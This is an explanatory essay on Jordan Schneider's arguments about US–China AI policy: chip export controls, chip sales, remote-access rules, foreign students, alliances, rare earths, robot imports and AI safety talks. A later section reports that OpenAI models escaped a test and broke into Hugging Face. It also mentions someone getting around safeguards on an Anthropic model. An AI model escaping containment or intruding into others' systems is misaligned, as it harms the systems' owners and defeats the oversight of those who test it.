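Schneider takes some companies' lost revenue seriously. He said Intel had earned 35 per cent of its revenue from selling processors to China, and toolmakers had earned 30 or 40 per cent of theirs there in some years. He was less concerned about Nvidia, then worth $4 trillion, which he thought could keep improving its chips without another $10 billion in sales.

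The toolmakers' revenue from China rose after 2022, but this is weaker evidence for Schneider than it seems. Patel attributed the rise to loopholes, so the stricter controls that Schneider wants would cost the companies more. Patel also said that the restrictions had led them to massively expand production outside the United States, in Malaysia and Singapore.

Retaliation is probably the larger drawback. In 2022 Goldberg said China had few good ways to respond soon. Three years later Beijing announced export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The United States had just introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on the Entity List. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, Washington suspended the rule for a year in exchange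 for China suspending its controls.

Schneider acknowledged in June 2026 that fear of losing rare earths was holding the administration back. He suggested that Congress could impose controls instead, so that the president could tell Beijing he had no choice. This might help in negotiations, but China could still respond to an act of Congress by cutting off rare earths.

The technology writer Ben Thompson argues that cutting China off from chips made in Taiwan makes an invasion more likely, because China has less to lose from a war if it doesn't depend on them. Schneider conceded that this might matter slightly. But he thought a Chinese leader would consider domestic politics, the reliability of the army, events in Taipei and the willingness of America and Japan to fight long before AI chips, which he ranked "about the 12th thing". He said an American lead in military AI might even deter an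 attack.

Chris Miller added that most of the advanced chips China gets from Taiwan are for phones and computers, and Heim noted that most Chinese companies may still order non-AI chips from TSMC. So even with the controls, China would lose a great deal in a war.

Schneider's reply is convincing about the present, but it fits poorly with his claim that chips will shape the century. If Beijing came to agree with that claim, access to chips would presumably matter more to it. Miller answered in 2025 that Xi Jinping did not seem convinced, since SMIC was still using its best production lines for smartphone chips.

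### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Lutnick has said he wants China to become addicted to American technology. The argument is that Chinese developers who use Nvidia chips will keep writing software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and that Huawei will have fewer customers to learn from. The H20 looks like a good chip for this purpose. Heim said it was seven times slower than the H100 at arithmetic, which makes it poor for training, but that its memory was faster than any Chinese chip's, which makes it very good for inference.

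Schneider judges national power largely by how much AI each country can run, so he sees the H20 chip's strength at inference as a reason not to sell it to China. The H20 is a better compromise for someone who only wants to slow Chinese training.

Schneider called the idea of locking China into CUDA far-fetched. He said that selling chips alone gives America little control, because Chinese companies would run their own models on them in their own data centres. He also doubted that Alibaba or Tencent would bet their future on a supplier that Trump could cut off with one post. Heim compared switching to Huawei with the one-time cost Google paid when it moved to its own chips, but he conceded that Huawei's software would improve more slowly if fewer people used it. Selling chips would therefore probably delay Huawei somewhat, but China would have far more computing power in the meantime.

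Schneider does not oppose every sale. After the H20 decision he said that the United States could have asked China to scuttle some submarines or stop harassing the Philippines, or could have spent its 15 per cent on drones for Taiwan or more staff for BIS. Heim was also willing to trade chips for real security concessions, but thought that money alone was not enough. He preferred to let Chinese firms rent computing power from American cloud companies, because those companies could cut them off later.

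Trump announced the H200 sales on the same day that federal prosecutors celebrated stopping $160 million worth of smuggled Nvidia chips, including H200s. Alperovitch called the decision "a disaster". Schneider said the United States could be confident of keeping its lead in computing power if it withheld chips and tools, but warned that with large sales it was unclear who would lead in five to 15 years. His July 2026 forecast that the ratio would hold for five years therefore seems to assume that sales stay modest.

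The official terms leave room for large shipments. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) caps shipments of a chip to China at half the number sold for use in the United States and requires exporters to show that American buyers won't go short. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* concludes that the H200 decision helps Chinese firms offset some of their shortage of computing power for training in the short term.

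### From chips to models and rented computing

In June 2026 the administration used export controls against an American company's model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Three days after its release, BIS sent Anthropic a private letter barring foreigners from using it, including those living in the United States, apparently because someone had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't easily check every user's nationality, so it took the model offline for everyone. The shutdown was temporary, and Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2.

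BIS had used the same kind of letter to ban the H20 in 2025. Such letters are quick, but only the company that receives one knows its terms. McGuire thought some limits on foreign access to models were necessary, but he called the situation insane because Canadians couldn't use Fable while the chips to build such models could still reach China through loopholes. He also argued that a large lead over China would give Washington time to write better rules.

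Schneider was somewhat more forgiving. He said a government knows what a fighter jet can do years before deciding who may buy it, while nobody knows everything a model can do until many people have tried it. But he warned that if companies couldn't release better models, much of the money going into data centres would be wasted.

The remote-access rule of 16 November 2026 returned the focus to China. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that suppliers need a licence for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies above a threshold of 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of processing power. An H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals only about 760 H100s. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt. Data centres must also identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration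 moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

According to ChinaTalk, chips rented abroad supply more than a third of China's computing power, so the rule could have a large effect. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and tightens checks on chip factories. McGuire had warned in June that a front company in Malaysia could still order advanced chips from TSMC for a Chinese customer.

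Schneider's opinion of the rule is not on record. Parts of it resemble what he has asked for, such as the threat of import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, but others resemble what he criticised in 2024. Existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence. *Chinese AI Firms Scramble for Nvidia Chips After Huang Exit* (Wright, 2026) describes Chinese companies rushing to secure overseas computing power before the rule arrived.

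The administration may not keep to this course. Huang resigned from Nvidia days before the rule came out, amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive. But according to The Long Game's *The Question Jensen Huang Brings Back to Washington* (2026), the company has rehired him at Trump's request and still wants to sell to China. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group describes a choice between making deals with Beijing and enforcing the controls robustly, but considers something in between more likely.

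## Talent, alliances and agreement with Beijing

In April 2025 Schneider wrote that he worried most about Donald Trump weakening America's alliances and making the country less attractive to highly skilled foreigners, because both policies might do irreversible harm to American power. He was introducing *How to Lose a Tech War*, ChinaTalk's reprint of a Washington Post article he wrote with Angela Shen, ChinaTalk's robotics and biotechnology analyst. The Post had titled the article *Trump’s Crackdown on Foreign Students Is a Gift to China* (2025).

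### Foreign students

In the month before the article, the US government had revoked the visas or ended the exchange records of about 1,400 foreign students and scholars. Schneider and Angela Shen wrote that some had lost their status over as little as a dismissed traffic ticket, and that officials had not explained how they chose people. The administration had also frozen research grants and threatened to stop Harvard from enrolling foreign students.

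They argue that American science depends on foreign students, that most of those students stay, and that fewer will come if they can't count on finishing their degrees. China would benefit because it already offers scientists abroad research money and help for their families.

For the first two steps, they report that international students earn about 42 per cent of American doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). In recent years, about 75 per cent of these graduates have stayed in the United States, as have about 90 per cent of the Chinese graduates. Half of the people with advanced STEM degrees in the defence industry come from abroad, and immigrants co-founded 60 per cent of the top American AI companies. A National Bureau of Economic Research study credits immigrants with 36 per cent of American innovation in recent decades, although that figure covers all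 immigrants, not only former students.

Stay rates describe people who began their degrees years ago, under older rules. Most of those graduates wanted to stay and managed to, but the rates don't measure how many will want to stay in future, and they leave out anyone who never applies. Foreigners earn 42 of every 100 new STEM doctorates, and about 32 of those 42 graduates stay. If the stay rate fell to 60 per cent, about 25 would stay. If it held at 75 per cent but 15 per cent fewer foreigners earned doctorates, about 27 would stay, and the stay rate would not reflect the loss.

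Enrolment figures are therefore a better early test. The table combines the annual count in IIE's *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students in 2025-2026 School Year* (2026) with IIE's survey of 809 institutions this autumn. The Korea Times' *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%* (2026) and iFeng, a Chinese news site, covered the survey.

| International students in the US | 2025/26, change on year | Autumn 2026, change on year |
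|---|---|---|
| All | -3% | -9% |
| New arrivals | -18% | -15% |
| Undergraduates | -0.3% | -3% |
| Graduate students | -13% | -15% |
| Doctoral students only | +3% | not reported |
| Graduates on work training (OPT) | +14% | -6% |

The fall in new arrivals fits the warning well. Universities blamed visa and entry restrictions, rising costs and recruitment by other countries. But the article relies mostly on doctorates, and the number of doctoral students rose. That is only mildly reassuring, because a doctorate takes years, so most of these students probably enrolled before the crackdown.

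The Chinese figures are weaker evidence for Schneider's case. Brookings' *Can studying in the US survive geopolitics?* puts the peak in Chinese enrolment at about 372,000 in 2019 and attributes the decline to the pandemic and to tension between the two governments. IIE counted 254,458 Chinese students in 2025/26, 4 per cent fewer than a year earlier, so about nine-tenths of the fall since 2019 came before that year.

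Not every student America loses goes to China. Brookings lists Canada, Britain, Australia and Japan as the likely beneficiaries, but adds that many of China's best students now stay home. Those who stay help China directly, while an Indian engineer who chooses Canada over America mostly helps Canada.

It is too early to say whether the harm is irreversible. Brookings reported that more than 4,700 students had lost their status, but the administration restored some of them on 25 April, four days after the article came out. More restrictions have followed. iFeng reports that in October the government proposed charging universities $70,000 for each graduate who applies to work under OPT, the programme that lets foreign graduates gain experience in their field. A court has blocked a separate rule that would have limited students' stays to four years. A later president could drop these policies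 quickly, but families planning a degree might take longer to trust the United States again.

### The espionage objection

Schneider and Angela Shen say little about spying, which is the main argument for keeping Chinese students out. Miles Yu, a China adviser in the first Trump administration, made that argument in a 2024 essay. According to a critical opinion article in Asia Times, Yu thinks China exploits American universities to acquire research, and he wants to restrict academic ties sharply. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced plans to revoke or block visas for Chinese students in sensitive fields.

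A researcher can settle in California and still send files to China, so high stay rates don't refute Yu's argument. A few thefts could matter more than the work of thousands of honest researchers. Schneider also takes theft seriously, since he expects China to copy American methods and steal model weights.

Broad suspicion has a poor record, however. Brookings notes that the China Initiative, a government campaign against economic espionage, cleared most of the people it investigated before officials shut it down. The traffic-ticket cases that Schneider and Angela Shen described had nothing to do with espionage. If the United States excluded a whole nationality, it would also lose most of the Chinese graduates who have been staying. The evidence supports checking particular people and laboratories.

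Schneider's premise that algorithms will even out between the two countries creates a harder problem for him. On Mallaby's Council on Foreign Relations podcast in July 2026, he extended it to "how smart your scientists are". If so, losing scientists should matter much less than losing chips, and it is hard to see how losing them could hand China a "generation-defining victory". The two views are easier to reconcile in robotics, batteries and chipmaking, which Schneider and Angela Shen were also writing about, because those industries depend on skills that a rival can't download.

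### Alliances

Schneider explained his view of alliances most fully in an April 2025 interview with Rush Doshi, who had worked on China at Joe Biden's National Security Council. The ChinaTalk show note for the episode suggests that America's relationship with its allies may decide whether this becomes China's century.

In the ChinaTalk transcript, Schneider says the United States and China each produce about a quarter of world output and will probably continue to do so for decades, so in most futures their economies will be uncomfortably close in size. He thinks rebuilding American industry is too slow to change that, because even perfect policies might add only 0.5 to 2 per cent a year to manufacturing. The rest of the world is much larger than either country and, in his view, more likely to side with Washington than with the Communist Party. He concludes that winning it over is the most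 straightforward way to change the balance of power.

He also treats alliances as insurance. He said that even if China has a 50 per cent chance of failing, America must prepare for the other 50 per cent.

Doshi estimates that the United States and its allies together have about three times China's output at market exchange rates and twice its output after adjusting for prices. He was more pessimistic than Schneider about the United States alone, which he expects to have about a quarter of China's manufacturing by 2030.

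Allies don't always act together, so the combined size of their economies shows only what they could do. Schneider himself worried about smaller countries trying to coordinate without American help. He condemned Vice President J.D. Vance's support for the AfD, a German far-right party, as a sign of a "very insidious mindset". Yet he admitted that Biden's friendlier approach had not persuaded Germany to spend heavily on defence, and that Germany did so only after Trump's officials made it doubt American protection.

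Schneider himself would threaten allied companies with fines and delisting to enforce chip controls. That might work on a few firms, but if Washington did it often, it would damage the goodwill he wants to preserve.

A year later, Chatham House's *Trump’s treatment of US allies has weakened his negotiating position with Xi* (2026) supported much of his warning and found that Beijing was gaining from the divisions. It also noted that Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips and AI, had attracted 14 partners since December 2025. Governments that join evidently still want to work with Washington, so the damage to alliances does not look irreversible so far.

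### Rare earths and trade bargaining

Schneider discussed China's rare-earth controls with Chris McGuire and Chris Miller on 10 October 2025, just after Beijing announced them. Under the rules, Beijing claimed authority over products made anywhere in the world if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1 per cent of their value.

In ChinaTalk's recording, Schneider predicted that the threat would encourage other countries to build their own refineries, even if negotiators soon got it withdrawn. He joked that people who say chip controls only speed up China's development of its own chips should expect the same result here. The comparison also weakens his own position, unless chips are much harder to replace than refined metals. Miller thinks they are, and McGuire estimated that a serious effort could restore substantial rare-earth production in one or two years.

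That estimate may be optimistic. Niko Ciminelli, an investor who advises SemiAnalysis, told Schneider in June 2026 that even enormous investment in robot motors and their magnets might get America only a quarter of the way to catching up in a decade. Schneider's remark that month about the administration's fear of losing rare earths suggests that China's leverage had lasted at least eight months.

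Schneider named chips and access to the financial system as America's two resilient sources of leverage. When Miller asked how much economic pain Xi Jinping would accept, Schneider said Xi believes Chinese society can bear a great deal, and cited Xi's hard upbringing and the long Covid lockdowns. He thought the White House could also tolerate pain, since it had kept its tariffs. Miller was less sure, because the White House had reacted immediately to threats to car factories that spring.

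Schneider also wondered whether the confrontation might lead to a grand bargain. He mentioned a reported Chinese offer to invest a trillion dollars in the United States, but said accepting it would mean giving up on rebuilding domestic manufacturing.

### Drones and humanoid robots

The same dependence on Chinese parts makes Schneider doubtful about banning Chinese robots. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped approving new foreign-made models of mobile robots, from humanoids to robot vacuum cleaners. Fortune (2026) reports that manufacturers shipped about 15,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. The Chinese companies Unitree and AgiBot each shipped more than 5,000, while American rivals such as Tesla each shipped a few hundred at most.

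In ChinaTalk's *FCC’s Adam Chan on the New Robot Rule*, Schneider pointed out that Ukraine still can't build drones without Chinese parts, although no country has had a stronger reason to try. He suggested that America might therefore have to choose between Chinese robots and no competitive robot industry. Chan, the FCC chairman's national security counsel, replied that dependence is cheapest to fix early. He said companies had invested more than $5 billion in drones since a similar ban, and dozens had promised to expand router production in America.

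Investment and promises have not yet produced working factories, and routers don't need powerful magnets. But the robot rule allows small imports for product development and lets companies apply for exemptions, so it is less drastic than it sounds. Schneider asked whether it left room for production in allied countries. Chan said foreign companies could apply, but that the emphasis was on making robots in America.

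Schneider had compared robots with electric cars in ChinaTalk's *The Robots Are Here*, recorded a month earlier. If America bans Chinese electric cars, he said, drivers pay more but can still buy from established companies. If robots become as important as his guests expect, a country without them would miss a new source of productivity. He has not said that the FCC should withdraw its rule.

### Whether a lead makes America safer

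Schneider discussed AI danger with Mallaby in the week that OpenAI admitted two of its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Schneider, Hugging Face suspected Chinese hackers and called the FBI, then learned two days later that OpenAI's models were responsible. He said that a week earlier he would have trusted the labs to move chips and staff into safety work when needed. He now thought somebody might have to force them, but he had no good design for a regulator.

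Mallaby argued that slowing American models makes little sense unless Chinese ones slow down too, since the threat would grow while America's defences did not improve. Schneider answered that a lead is useful in itself, because if American companies have the best model first, they can use it to find and fix software flaws before an equally capable Chinese model reaches hackers.

He added that attackers need chips, and that even if a future Chinese model matched the best American one, China's Ministry of State Security would have a tenth or perhaps a hundredth as many chips to run it on. Hacking used to need almost no equipment, he said, but may soon need a data centre worth millions of dollars. He hoped that rising costs would eventually leave only governments able to mount such attacks. People in cybersecurity had told him to expect two or three awkward years, followed by much safer software.

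The argument about fixing flaws holds only if owners install the fixes. Chinese models have trailed by only months, so organisations that are slow to install them would still be exposed when the next Chinese model arrived. Schneider worried particularly about the central banks of Nigeria and Kenya.

His argument about chips is weaker. His compute ratio of between 10 and 13 supports a tenth, not a hundredth. The ratio also compares whole economies, while a spy agency can concentrate its chips on a few targets. A gang that extorts money from banks could also afford a few million dollars.

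Mallaby asked about biological weapons, since people in a shopping mall can't be patched like software. Schneider said he had no good answer and suggested that Mallaby invite another guest. This leaves a large gap in the case for relying on an American lead. Mallaby then recalled the IRA's warning to Margaret Thatcher that it had to be lucky only once, while she had to be lucky every time. Fewer chips mean fewer attempts, which helps the defender, but one successful attack may still be enough.

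Schneider first limited his claim to the next two or three years. He then corrected himself and said that over 10 to 20 years he would rather America had more computing power, because that would be the better position in many possible futures. Someone could accept that and still want an agreement with China now.

### Waiting for Beijing to worry

Schneider thinks that China's leaders don't yet believe AI is dangerous, and that an agreement will be much easier once they do. He expects them to change their minds when a Chinese model does something like what OpenAI's models did, perhaps releasing secret party documents.

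He very roughly estimated a 30 per cent chance that safety methods improve enough to prevent such incidents, in which case the world may be fine. In the other 70 per cent, he expects the Chinese state to respond in some way, though not necessarily through a treaty. He thinks China might restrict its own models without any summit or American concessions.

He compared this with climate change, which the Chinese government came to see as a problem for its own reasons during the 2010s. He also noted that governments can change position quickly. The Trump administration dismissed AI safety until Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in April 2026, and Beijing went from playing down Covid to imposing lockdowns. In his July speech, Xi praised open models but also called for AI to be safe and controllable, which Schneider read as leaving Xi room to change course.

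The precedents make a sudden change in Beijing plausible, but it could still come too late. Governments had decades of warming measurements before the worst damage, whereas the first serious AI incident might already be a disaster. Chinese officials might also hide an incident, or tighten control at home while leaving dangerous models available for anyone to download. Schneider's two cases leave out models that never misbehave on their own but help a person build a weapon.

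Still, he makes a good point about bargaining. If Beijing doesn't believe in the danger, Washington would have to offer it something in return for cooperation, perhaps chips, and could not expect it to comply with much enthusiasm.

### The talks since July

The two governments began talking sooner than Schneider's account would suggest. Curi and Caputo reported in *Scoop* (2026) on 16 September that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was open to discussing shared risks. Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York four days later. Lim and Kok reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) that the two sides agreed to keep talking and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Sedensky also described the plan in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

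Bessent called the meeting very successful, according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive.

Progress since then is less clear. On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), quoted Bessent as saying a new dialogue had begun. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* still described the talks as upcoming. Officials had not said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning. Neither government appears to have published a result by early December.

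An alert channel would have been useful in July if Hugging Face's suspicion of China had reached Beijing as an official accusation. But it would alert each government only after an incident had begun. The public proposals contain no limits on training or releasing models, so they do not resolve Mallaby's worry about Chinese open-weight models.
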